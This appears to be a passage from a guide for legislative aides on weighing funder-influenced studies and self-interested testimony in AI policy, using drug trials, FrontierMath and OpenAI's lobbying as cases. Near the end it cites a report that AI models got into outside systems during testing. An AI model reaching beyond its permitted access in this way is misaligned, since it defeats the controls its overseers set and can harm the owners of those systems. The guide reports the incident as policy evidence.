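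Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, wants quality checks that take the funder into account. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) also quotes her as calling the evidence "definitive". Her own review was more cautious, rating the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

One innocent explanation is that companies sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) controlled for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was tested against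 the same competitors without its maker's involvement. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker ones to compare them with, so the ratios in Cochrane's review probably mix several effects.

Most of Oostrom's gap came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when she added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before a trial starts. Other people can then notice if the results never appear.

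Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs. Perhaps a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants an accurate answer because a false success would be expensive. If so, an aide should ask why the funder wanted the study as well as who the funder was.

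Tobacco companies notoriously began funding science in the 1950s to sow doubt about the dangers of smoking, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) used internal documents to trace one study that R.J. Reynolds designed to oppose a federal limit on smoking at work. The R.J. Reynolds study concluded that non-smokers were exposed to two to four times as much smoke at home as at work, but it counted some workplaces where the volunteers saw nobody smoke as "smoking workplaces". From the same data, Barnes and colleagues calculated that smoke-free workplaces would halve the exposure of people who lived with smokers.

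### Do companies flood regulators with technical material?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the related worry that well-resourced companies might send a regulator so much technical information that they gain an advantage over everyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments, which American federal agencies generally have to invite and consider before issuing a rule.

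The team collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets about AI. A docket is the file that an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. The team dropped comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and appended reports, which left 2,664. An AI model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. In a check against comments labelled by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the type.

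| Commenter | Citations at equal length (business = 1) | Own work among research cited | Preprints among those self-citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 117 of 748 (16%) | 64% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 7 of 443 (2%) | 29% |
| Government | 2.2 | 27 of 173 (16%) | 19% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 179 of 1,302 (14%) | 49% |
| University | 2.4 | 462 of 1,146 (40%) | 39% |

By these estimates, a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Individuals cited even less than businesses.

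This counts against the idea that companies flood regulators with technical material in their comments, since a company that did so should cite more than its opponents. The raw totals also count against it, which matters because holding length equal could hide flooding done through longer comments. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but cited far fewer research works than civil society or universities did.

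The appended reports are a bigger gap, because an appendix is an obvious place to put 300 pages of technical material. However, only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and many of the extra attachments were the same comment in another file format. Companies may also leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate businesses did. Comments are also only one way to reach an official, and Wei and colleagues heard about private meetings and dinners as well. Tran and colleagues therefore conclude only that there is little support for comments *alone* as a means of information capture.

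They also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, as an earlier study had found in public health, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. About 56 per cent of the 779 commenters in this analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them made 55 per cent of the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. So it is more useful to check whether a particular organisation relies on its own work than to assume that companies do.

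When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before other experts review them for a journal. That figure rests on only 117 citations, and the true share could plausibly be between 55 and 72 per cent. Preprints are also normal in AI research. They made up 42 per cent of all the research that commenters cited, with no reliable difference between groups. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do so more often.

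None of this measures who was right. A comment could cite 30 good studies of audit laws that cover every company and still be wrong about a bill that exempts small ones, while an engineer could correctly report, without any citation, that her company's last audit took a month. Self-citation isn't a fault in itself, because someone who has run the only study of a question has to cite it.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the choices a regulator has, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them, but they did not examine how commenters used their sources. A campaign group can cite four types of source that all favour the same bill, and the researchers concede that their data don't record which options a comment supports. They work at a university, and universities do well on a measure that gives higher scores for citing research.

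### Evidence that only the company holds

Companies may cite less partly because they have never published much of what they know. Outsiders therefore can't look up some of the most important evidence about AI.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with building weapons. The developer wrote the requests, ran the test and decided whether to publish the result. If it ran ten tests and reported the best one, the 98 per cent figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. An aide should ask how many tests the developer ran, whether it decided beforehand which ones to report, and whether any outsider could add their own requests. An outside evaluator helps, although people also dispute the independence of evaluators such as METR.

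Incident reports can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer reports 12 serious incidents in a year and its rival reports two. The first may have more dangerous models, but it may also have six times as many users, or a larger team looking for incidents. If legislators punish whichever company reports more, both will have a reason to search less thoroughly the next year. The counts become more useful if a law defines an incident and companies disclose how many people use their models.

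Suppose an AI developer tells a legislative committee that its engineers write twice as much code since they started using its model. That may be accurate, but they may not finish twice as many products, since somebody has to review and repair the extra code. The company chose a measure that rises easily, and the figure helps it with customers and with legislators who worry about slowing down a useful technology. A committee member could ask how many finished products the engineers released before and after, and whether anything else changed at the same time.

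### FrontierMath and the funder nobody could see

In those cases the aide at least knows who is speaking. She can't allow for a stake that nobody has told her about.

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the test, but the public had no way of knowing that at the time. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 per cent. The previous best was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

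Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions to all but 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions.

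Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the work either. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, one contractor wrote that most of them seemed to think the questions and answers would stay fully private. Epoch's contract didn't prevent it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch has admitted that it should have been more open.

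None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. People at OpenAI denied using the problems to develop the model. But Epoch's project lead said that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. In November, an aide listing interests would have recorded Epoch as independent of OpenAI, and she could not have discovered the mistake from public records, however carefully she checked them. To find out, she would have had to ask Epoch directly who paid for the test, who owned it, and whether any contract limited what Epoch could say.

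### A checklist for one study

Five questions cover most of the ways in which a funder can tilt a study.

1. Who chose the question? Whoever did probably had a say in the comparison and the outcome measure too.
2. Who holds the data? Barnes and colleagues could correct the 16 Cities Study only because they had its figures. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, looked at 69 industry-sponsored trials in a leading medical journal. Academic authors had entered the data independently in just one.
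3. What did the researchers fix in advance? A plan with a date on it makes it harder to change the outcome measure after seeing the results.
4. Would a null result, one that found no effect, have appeared? If the funder could block publication, the reader may be seeing only the studies that it liked.
5. Who has repeated it? The best person to do so is someone with a different stake, or none.

In a hypothetical case, a trade association announces that an audit law like the one in Illinois would cost the AI industry $6 billion a year. Its consultants asked 40 member companies what an outside audit would cost, got an average of $2 million, and multiplied that by 3,000 AI companies.

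The association chose to ask what it would cost to audit everyone, but the Illinois law covers only the largest developers. If ten companies qualify, the same survey gives a total of $20 million, or one three-hundredth of the headline figure. The consultants also left out any harm the audits might prevent, and they didn't subtract the cost of testing that companies already do.

The consultants won't release the survey answers, even anonymously. They wrote down no plan beforehand, which matters because a few very high answers can pull up an average. If the median company expected to pay $600,000, ten audits might cost nearer $6 million. The contract let the association decide whether to publish, and it would have had little reason to publicise a total of $6 million. Nobody has repeated the survey, and there will be no real invoices until the Illinois audits begin. The aide should reject the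 $6 billion. She might still keep the $2 million as a rough guess at the price of one audit, while noting that it comes from companies that would have to pay for the audits and would like the price to sound high.

The same questions apply to money from people who worry about AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, including $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. A donor who fears rapid progress in AI might welcome high scores as a warning, and OpenAI might welcome them as advertising, so the two funders' interests don't offset each other.

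FrontierMath's scoring is largely fixed in advance. Each problem has a correct answer, and a model gets one point for giving it and nothing for anything else, according to Our World in Data. Epoch therefore has little room to score generously, although it can still choose how long a model may work on a problem. Low scores do appear, such as the 2.0 per cent recorded before o3, and Epoch is free to publish results for any model.

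The benchmark does worse on the other questions. OpenAI commissioned the original problems before the donor paid to improve them, and Epoch can't share those problems and answers without OpenAI's written permission. Our World in Data counts only 12 problems as public, too few for an outsider to repeat the test properly. An aide suspicious of the safety donor would find that the benchmark's main weaknesses come from the contract with OpenAI. To check a surprising score, she could look for results on a different set of hard problems that neither funder paid for.

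## How much weight to give a claim that cannot be checked

Even after reading the bill and the studies, an aide will have to take some claims on trust. It would hardly matter who made an argument if she could check every step of it. For claims she can't check, she has to decide how far a witness's word should change her mind, and simple arithmetic helps.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose the aide thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a bill would drive start-ups out of the market. An investor in start-ups then tells the committee that it would. The aide should ask how likely the investor would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*.

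The bill would cost the investor money, so he would probably complain about it either way. Say the chance is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. She then turns her 30 per cent into odds, multiplies by the ratio and turns the result back into a probability:

- odds before he speaks: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43
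- odds afterwards: 0.43 × 1.19 = 0.51
- probability afterwards: 0.51 ÷ 1.51, or about 34 per cent

This is Bayes' rule in a form that is easier to use by hand. The same steps work for other speakers.

| What the aide hears | Chance of hearing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investor in start-ups says the bill would drive them out | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% |
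| An expert with no stake says so | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 75% |
| The bill's sponsor admits it | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 87% |

The investor's testimony barely changes her confidence in the claim, because she could have predicted it from his interests. It would count against the claim only if he were *more* likely to make it when it is false, and there is usually no reason to think he is. People who become more confident that a claim is false because a lobbyist made it are therefore usually making a mistake.

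She would learn more if the investor did not complain. With the same numbers, the chance of that is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false, so her confidence in the claim would fall to about 10 per cent.

The sponsor's admission is a *statement against interest*, one that harms the speaker if people believe it. Most sponsors wouldn't admit to such a problem even if it were real, which is why the figure in the table is only 0.30. But the ratio also depends on how many would invent the problem, and hardly any would.

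But the admission has to actually harm the sponsor's interests. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites a finding that managers who volunteer bad news about future earnings seem more credible, at least for a while. A sponsor might therefore concede a small point to win trust on a larger one. If the chance of a false admission were 0.10 instead of 0.02, the aide's belief would rise only to 56 per cent.

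Repetition can also mislead her. If ten investors make the same complaint and she multiplies by 1.19 ten times, she reaches 70 per cent. That would be correct only if each of them had investigated the question separately. If they all got the claim from one newsletter, she should multiply only once.

### When silence counts against a claim

Suppose the investor's firm has the accounts of 200 start-ups and could calculate what the bill would cost each of them. He tells the committee that many would close, but he shows no figures. If the claim were true, the figures would probably support him and he would probably show them. Say the chance that he shows nothing is 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The ratio of these chances is one third, so the aide's belief in the claim falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

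Economists have studied an extreme version of this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes *persuasion games*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, as situations in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's lifetime cost. The buyer can check the chart, but the salesman chose which chart to bring.

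Withholding information works surprisingly badly in these games. Suppose the firm has calculated what share of its start-ups would close, and the aide considers 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent equally likely. The firm wants her to believe the share is as high as possible.

1. If the figure is 40, the firm publishes it.
2. Silence therefore means 30 or less. The aide's best guess would be the average of the remaining figures, which is 15, so a firm with a figure of 30 or 20 does better by publishing too.
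3. Silence now means 10 or 0, which averages 5, so a firm with a figure of 10 also publishes.
4. Only a firm with a figure of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the aide can treat silence as a zero.

This result, called *unravelling*, requires that the audience can verify whatever the speaker shows and knows that the speaker has the data. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling can fail when listeners are unsure what the speaker knows, because a speaker with bad figures can then pass for one with none.

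The second condition often fails in policy debates. If the aide thinks there is only an even chance that the firm has done the calculation, its silence should lower her belief to about 23 per cent instead of 12.5. She can learn more by asking the investor, on the record, whether the figures exist. If he says they do but refuses to share them, she should ask why. He may have promised the start-ups to keep their accounts confidential. He would then refuse whatever the accounts showed, so she would learn very little from his refusal.

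People often don't realise that someone who withholds information may be hiding something bad. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) cites research on films that studios released without showing them to critics first. These films earned more than films with bad reviews, partly because some people didn't realise why there were no reviews. So a company can gain by withholding bad results if legislators don't ask about them.

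A speaker's silence is much weaker evidence when nobody can check the speaker's claims and lying carries no penalty. Economists call such claims *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different outcome. In the model, the speaker conveys only a rough range that contains the truth.

Suppose a company knows how long an audit would delay its next model. The committee knows only that the delay is between 0 and 12 months, with every length equally likely. The company wants the committee to believe the delay is exactly one month longer than it really is, because a longer estimate would alarm investors. An exact figure wouldn't be credible, because the committee would subtract a month, the company would add another to make up for it, and so on.

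At best, the company can credibly say whether the delay is shorter or longer than four months. The committee then assumes the average delay for that range, which is two months if the company says "short" and eight if it says "long". A company facing a four-month delay wants the committee to believe five, which is equally far from two and eight. Companies with shorter delays therefore prefer to say "short", and those with longer delays prefer to say "long". If the company wanted to add three months or more, the committee would learn nothing from its answer.

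An investor who wants the bill defeated whatever its effects would make the same claim in nearly every situation, so his unsupported word deserves little weight. Verifiable figures would deserve more, because he couldn't have given them if they were false.

### Evidence that an advocate has picked

Even verifiable figures can mislead if the speaker chooses which ones to show. *Filtered evidence* is evidence that someone selected because it supports a conclusion. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains the problem with a coin that is biased two to one towards either heads or tails. The two biases are equally likely beforehand. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

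The chance that the coin favours heads now depends heavily on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If he chose those three before looking, it is 89 per cent. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6 per cent. The listener therefore has to update on the speaker's choice to report these flips, as well as on the flips themselves.

The same applies to research on the start-up bill. Suppose each study of such bills has a 0.5 chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. If the aide picks three studies at random and all three support the claim, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 15.6, which raises her belief in the claim from 30 to 87 per cent.

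Now suppose an advocate has read ten studies and shows her three favourable ones. He can do this whenever at least three of the ten are favourable, which has a probability of 0.945 if the claim is true and 0.322 if it is false. The ratio is about 2.9, so her belief rises only to 56 per cent. If he had 30 studies to choose from, the ratio would be about 1.05, and seeing three favourable studies would barely change her belief.

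She can sometimes learn even more from where he stops. If she is sure that he would have shown her every favourable study he had, then exactly three of the ten were favourable. That is more likely if the claim is false, so her belief should fall to 20 per cent. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky describes how the listener's belief rises with every point the advocate makes and drops when he stops. In this example, her belief would rise from 30 per cent to 32, 40 and 56 as he presented the three studies, then fall to 20 once it was clear he had no more.

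*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* makes a similar argument about people who become more confident after hearing a weak case against their view. They may have reasoned that someone would have made a better case if one existed. But witnesses sometimes stop before they have given their best arguments. A lobbyist with a five-minute slot may have run out of time, so the aide should invite him to send the rest in writing.

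Yudkowsky warns against using all this as an excuse to ignore any evidence one dislikes. Someone who already follows a debate closely probably knows the best arguments on their own side, so they have no reason to assume that an opponent has left out any they haven't heard. They still have to deal with the facts the opponent presented. A newcomer who has heard only one side has much more reason to be careful.

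Hearing from an advocate on the other side also helps. Courts rely on this, since at least one side usually has a motive to present each piece of evidence. In the example, an opponent of the claim would supply the seven unfavourable studies. Yudkowsky thinks this works less well for problems with more than two sides, and AI policy has many such problems. Two large companies arguing over the details of an audit might both leave out the costs to customers.

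### Do listeners discount enough?

Someone who knows about a speaker's stake could in principle allow for it correctly. In experiments, people usually allow too little.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students, each assigned to be an estimator or an advisor. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators received a note disclosing this.

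*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) further examined why disclosure can backfire. In its main experiment, estimators judged the values of houses in Pittsburgh with help from advisors. The dissertation's version had 261 participants. Advisors had better information than estimators, such as the prices of comparable homes, and each estimator kept the same advisor for four houses. Advisors who had to disclose a conflict of interest copied out the warning by hand.

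| Average result | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: advice (true average $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: advice (true average about $190,400) | about $204,500 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimate | about $203,000 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
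| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisors exaggerated more when they had to disclose their conflict. In the coin experiment, disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimate grew by only about $2.50. The coin results are a little hard to interpret because people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

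The house experiment fixed that problem. Disclosure did make estimators discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice had gone up by $19,000. The resulting rise in their estimates was small enough to be due to chance, but their earnings fell by more than a third, which was too large a drop to be due to chance.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. Advisors may exaggerate to offset the skepticism they expect, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Follow-up studies found good evidence for the guilt explanation. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was more mixed, since some advisors toned down their advice because they feared nobody would believe it.

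Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. Some advisors got a prize only if the chooser picked the worse die. When these advisors recommended that die, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81 per cent did if the advisor disclosed it. Choosers who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less, but refusing it would have felt like calling the advisor corrupt.

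The pressure was weaker when people learned of the conflict of interest from someone else, decided in private, or had time to think. An aide can create all three conditions by looking up a lobbyist's interests herself and writing her assessment after he leaves.

A second opinion from someone without a conflict also helped. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that this worked only when listeners got both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which advisor had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A committee could come close to this by putting a company's witness and an independent engineer on the same panel.

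Other researchers have found that disclosure works better under some conditions. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisors could build a reputation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sunita Sah found that it helped where advisors had a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

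Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt gave advisors such a narrow range for the true value that anyone who went outside it was plainly lying, and feedback often exposed them. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically punished bad advisors once a listener asked for sanctions, a limitation that Church and Kuang acknowledged. Real advisors can usually say that they believed their own advice, and often they did.

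Cain is defending his own research, so he has a reputational stake. His criticism still seems right for many claims about AI policy. If a company forecasts that an audit will delay a model by a year, nobody can show that it was lying, even if the audit ends up taking a month. Claims about what a bill says are more like Koch and Schmidt's experiment, because anyone can read the bill and catch a witness who misstates it.

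Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure can also help by leading advisors to turn down conflicts of interest. Their advisors knew how many dots on a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a tiny part of it. When advisors couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse, raising the average overestimate from 29 dots to 92. In a second experiment, advisors could turn the conflict down. Without disclosure, 63 per cent accepted it. When they would have to disclose it, only 33 per cent did, and the share of people who guessed the number to within ten dots rose from 14 per cent to 35.

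A university researcher may be more likely to turn down a company's money if every witness has to declare their funding. Disclosure won't have this effect on a chipmaker, which can't stop having an interest in chip sales.

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public playing for a few dollars. Cain's dissertation allows that disclosure should help people with enough experience to know how much to discount, such as managers in government agencies. A committee aide who hears from lobbyists every week might do better than someone guessing the value of a jar of coins. But she seldom finds out which forecasts were right, so she may learn less from this experience than she thinks.

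### The numbers are guesses

The method's obvious weakness is that nobody knows the right probabilities, and someone who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting them. If an aide who dislikes the expert raises her estimate of the probability that he would make the claim even if it were false from 0.10 to 0.50, her confidence in the claim falls from 75 per cent to about 38. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the result may look more objective than it is.

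Ranges are better. The aide should write down the lowest and highest values she could defend to a colleague who disagrees with her, preferably before she hears the testimony. Then she should calculate the lowest and highest results and check whether her conclusion holds for both.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor's complaint | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 30% to 39% |
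| The expert's opinion | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 42% to 87% |
| The sponsor's admission | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 46% to 94% |
| The missing figures | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 8% to 24% |

Suppose she would recommend an exemption for start-ups if she thought the bill would more likely than not drive them out. The investor's complaint can't raise her belief above 50 per cent on any of these numbers, so she doesn't need to settle whether he would have made it with probability 0.80 or 0.70. The missing figures lower her belief throughout the range. The expert's opinion could leave her on either side of 50 per cent, so she should find out what it is based on before relying on it. The same goes for the sponsor's admission, because its weight depends heavily on a very small number that is hard to estimate.

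She should also vary the starting point. A colleague who began at 60 per cent would have favoured the exemption before the investor spoke. If the two of them disagree after the hearing, arguing about the investor's honesty may not settle it, because they already disagreed about start-ups before the hearing.

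## Telling sincere objections from strategic ones

The same arithmetic can help an aide estimate whether a witness means what he says, though she should first ask whether she needs to know. If a company objects that an audit bill would delay its models by a year, knowing whether it is sincere would help her very little in judging how long audits take, but much more in predicting what the company will do next. A *strategic objection* is one made for its effect on the outcome, whether or not it is true. If a legislature resolves a strategic objection, the objector will often raise another.

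Suppose the bill's sponsor could drop a requirement to publish a summary of each audit. Dropping the requirement should win the company's support if the company opposes the bill because the summary would reveal trade secrets, but if it wants no audits at all, the sponsor gives up the summary and gets nothing. Sincerity also matters when a company promises to do voluntarily what a bill would require, or when a legislature estimates how many inspectors it will need to make companies comply.

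### Six tests

The aide can start by checking whether the person held the view before having a stake in it. Old posts and papers can show that somebody did not invent a worry for a new employer, as Jack Clark's 2016 post about the boat-racing agent does. But a company may have hired someone because of an old view, in which case the stake still explains why the aide is hearing it. The test is also unfair to people who changed their minds because a job taught them something.

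The best way to catch deliberate deception is to compare what a party says in public with what it says in private. Private statements may come from emails that a court releases or documents that journalists obtain under freedom-of-information laws. This comparison won't catch people who have persuaded themselves, because they say the same thing everywhere. It can also make honest people look deceptive, because speeches tend to be about principles and lobbying about specific clauses. For example, a company can sincerely want regulation and still object to one paragraph of a bill.

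Another test is whether opposition softens when the legislature fixes the stated problem. Anthropic, for example, became more favorable to SB 1047 after the August amendments. The test detects people who would oppose the bill whatever it said, but it also catches people who had several sincere objections and mentioned only the most persuasive one, and people whose problem the amendment didn't really fix. A shrewd opponent may also pass the test by softening to get a weaker bill.

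Another test is how much a party gives up for its view. A developer that delays a product over a safety worry loses sales, which it probably wouldn't accept for a worry it had made up. But the delay may benefit the developer later if customers and regulators trust it more afterwards. A small organisation may be sincere but have nothing to give up. And a sacrifice shows at most that people care about their view, since many people have made sacrifices for false beliefs.

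Some parties change their standards of evidence when their interest changes. A trade association might dismiss forecasts of AI catastrophe as speculation, then cite a forecast that a bill will destroy 50,000 jobs. A safety group might accept one alarming laboratory test as proof of danger but demand controlled studies before believing that audits are expensive. Asking each party to apply one standard to both claims can expose this. But two cases are seldom exactly alike, so the party can nearly always point to some real difference between them.

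Finally, she can ask what would change the party's mind. Someone who would oppose the bill regardless may be unable to answer, or may name a condition that nobody could meet, such as proof that the law will never delay any product. But a sincere person may also struggle to answer. Someone who thinks governments have no business licensing software holds a value judgement that audit data need not change, and some witnesses are bad at answering hypothetical questions in front of a committee.

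A company with good advisers can prepare for several of these tests at once by keeping its private letters consistent with its speeches and having a reasonable-sounding condition ready, so the aide shouldn't treat each pass as independent evidence.

### After a concession fails

The test of whether opposition softens is the easiest to put into numbers. All of the following ones are illustrative. Suppose the aide thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company's objection is strategic. She expects a sincere objector to soften after a concession 70 per cent of the time and a strategic one 20 per cent of the time. The legislature makes the concession and the company doesn't soften:

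- if the objection is strategic: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- if it is sincere: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- probability that it is strategic: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent

If the company had softened, the probability would have fallen to about 22 per cent. Either way, the objection is as likely to be true as it was before.

The result does help with the next negotiation. The first concession had a 45 per cent chance of working, but a second, equally good one would now have only about a 34 per cent chance. The sponsor might reasonably look for votes elsewhere.

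As before, the answer depends on guesses. If amendments often fail to address the objection, so that sincere objectors soften only 40 per cent of the time, the company's refusal raises the probability that its objection is strategic to just 57 per cent. The aide should check that the concession met the objection before she draws conclusions from the response.

### OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. A month later, documents published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed that the company had privately asked European officials to narrow the EU's AI Act. This looks like a clear case of saying one thing in public and another in private.

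The dates make this less clear. OpenAI sent its seven-page paper to the officials in September 2022, eight months before the Senate hearing and before releasing ChatGPT. It argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict legal duties, and that drafting exam questions for a person to check was not a high-risk use. A person can believe all this and also believe that much more powerful systems need a licence. Altman was also open about disliking the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might leave Europe, though he soon withdrew the threat.

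Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, made a better criticism. He told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone suggested making them a legal minimum. If OpenAI was already taking those measures, the law should have cost it little. The innocent explanation is that it wanted to be able to change them quickly, and OpenAI did ask in its paper for permission to make safety updates without a lengthy official assessment. The strategic explanation is that it wanted to be able to drop them if they became expensive. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had commented at policymakers' request and that its public statements since then reflected how the technology had advanced.

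Altman's next appearance in the Senate is harder to reconcile with his first. According to Tech Brew (2025), he said in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous". Such a requirement is close to the licensing he had asked for. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises him as rejecting even rules that would make developers vet their own systems, which would be a larger reversal. An aide should look up the senator's exact question before relying on either version.

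New evidence could explain Altman's change of position. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that America's lead was narrow. That would be a reason to think licensing had greater downsides than before. But models had also become much more powerful since 2023, and their power was his original reason for wanting licences. Politics had changed too, since Republicans now controlled the White House and the Senate. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That seems the most likely explanation, though he may also have changed his mind.

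OpenAI's position on state laws has moved in the other direction. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed in March that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. In return, they would get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, and participants would be protected from state rules on frontier-model security, such as SB 1047. In August, OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so the proposal would have required nothing new of it.

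Eighteen months after the White House submission, the same executive, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI now "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for mandatory national rules on the most capable systems and said states should keep legislating until Congress acted. He endorsed four Californian bills and explained that OpenAI had not supported some of them before a recent jump in capabilities.

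That explanation is plausible. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports several incidents in which AI models, including OpenAI's, got into outside systems during testing. Such incidents could convince a company that voluntary controls are not enough. The article also mentions that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might prefer one predictable national law, and a company whose models were recently involved in such incidents has an obvious reason to want to look responsible.

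It helps a little to ask what OpenAI stood to lose by endorsing the four bills. All four had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so only the governor could still stop them. One regulates companies that sell synthetic DNA, another regulates auditors, and a third sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, clearly puts duties on a company like OpenAI. The endorsements are therefore quite weak evidence of sincerity.

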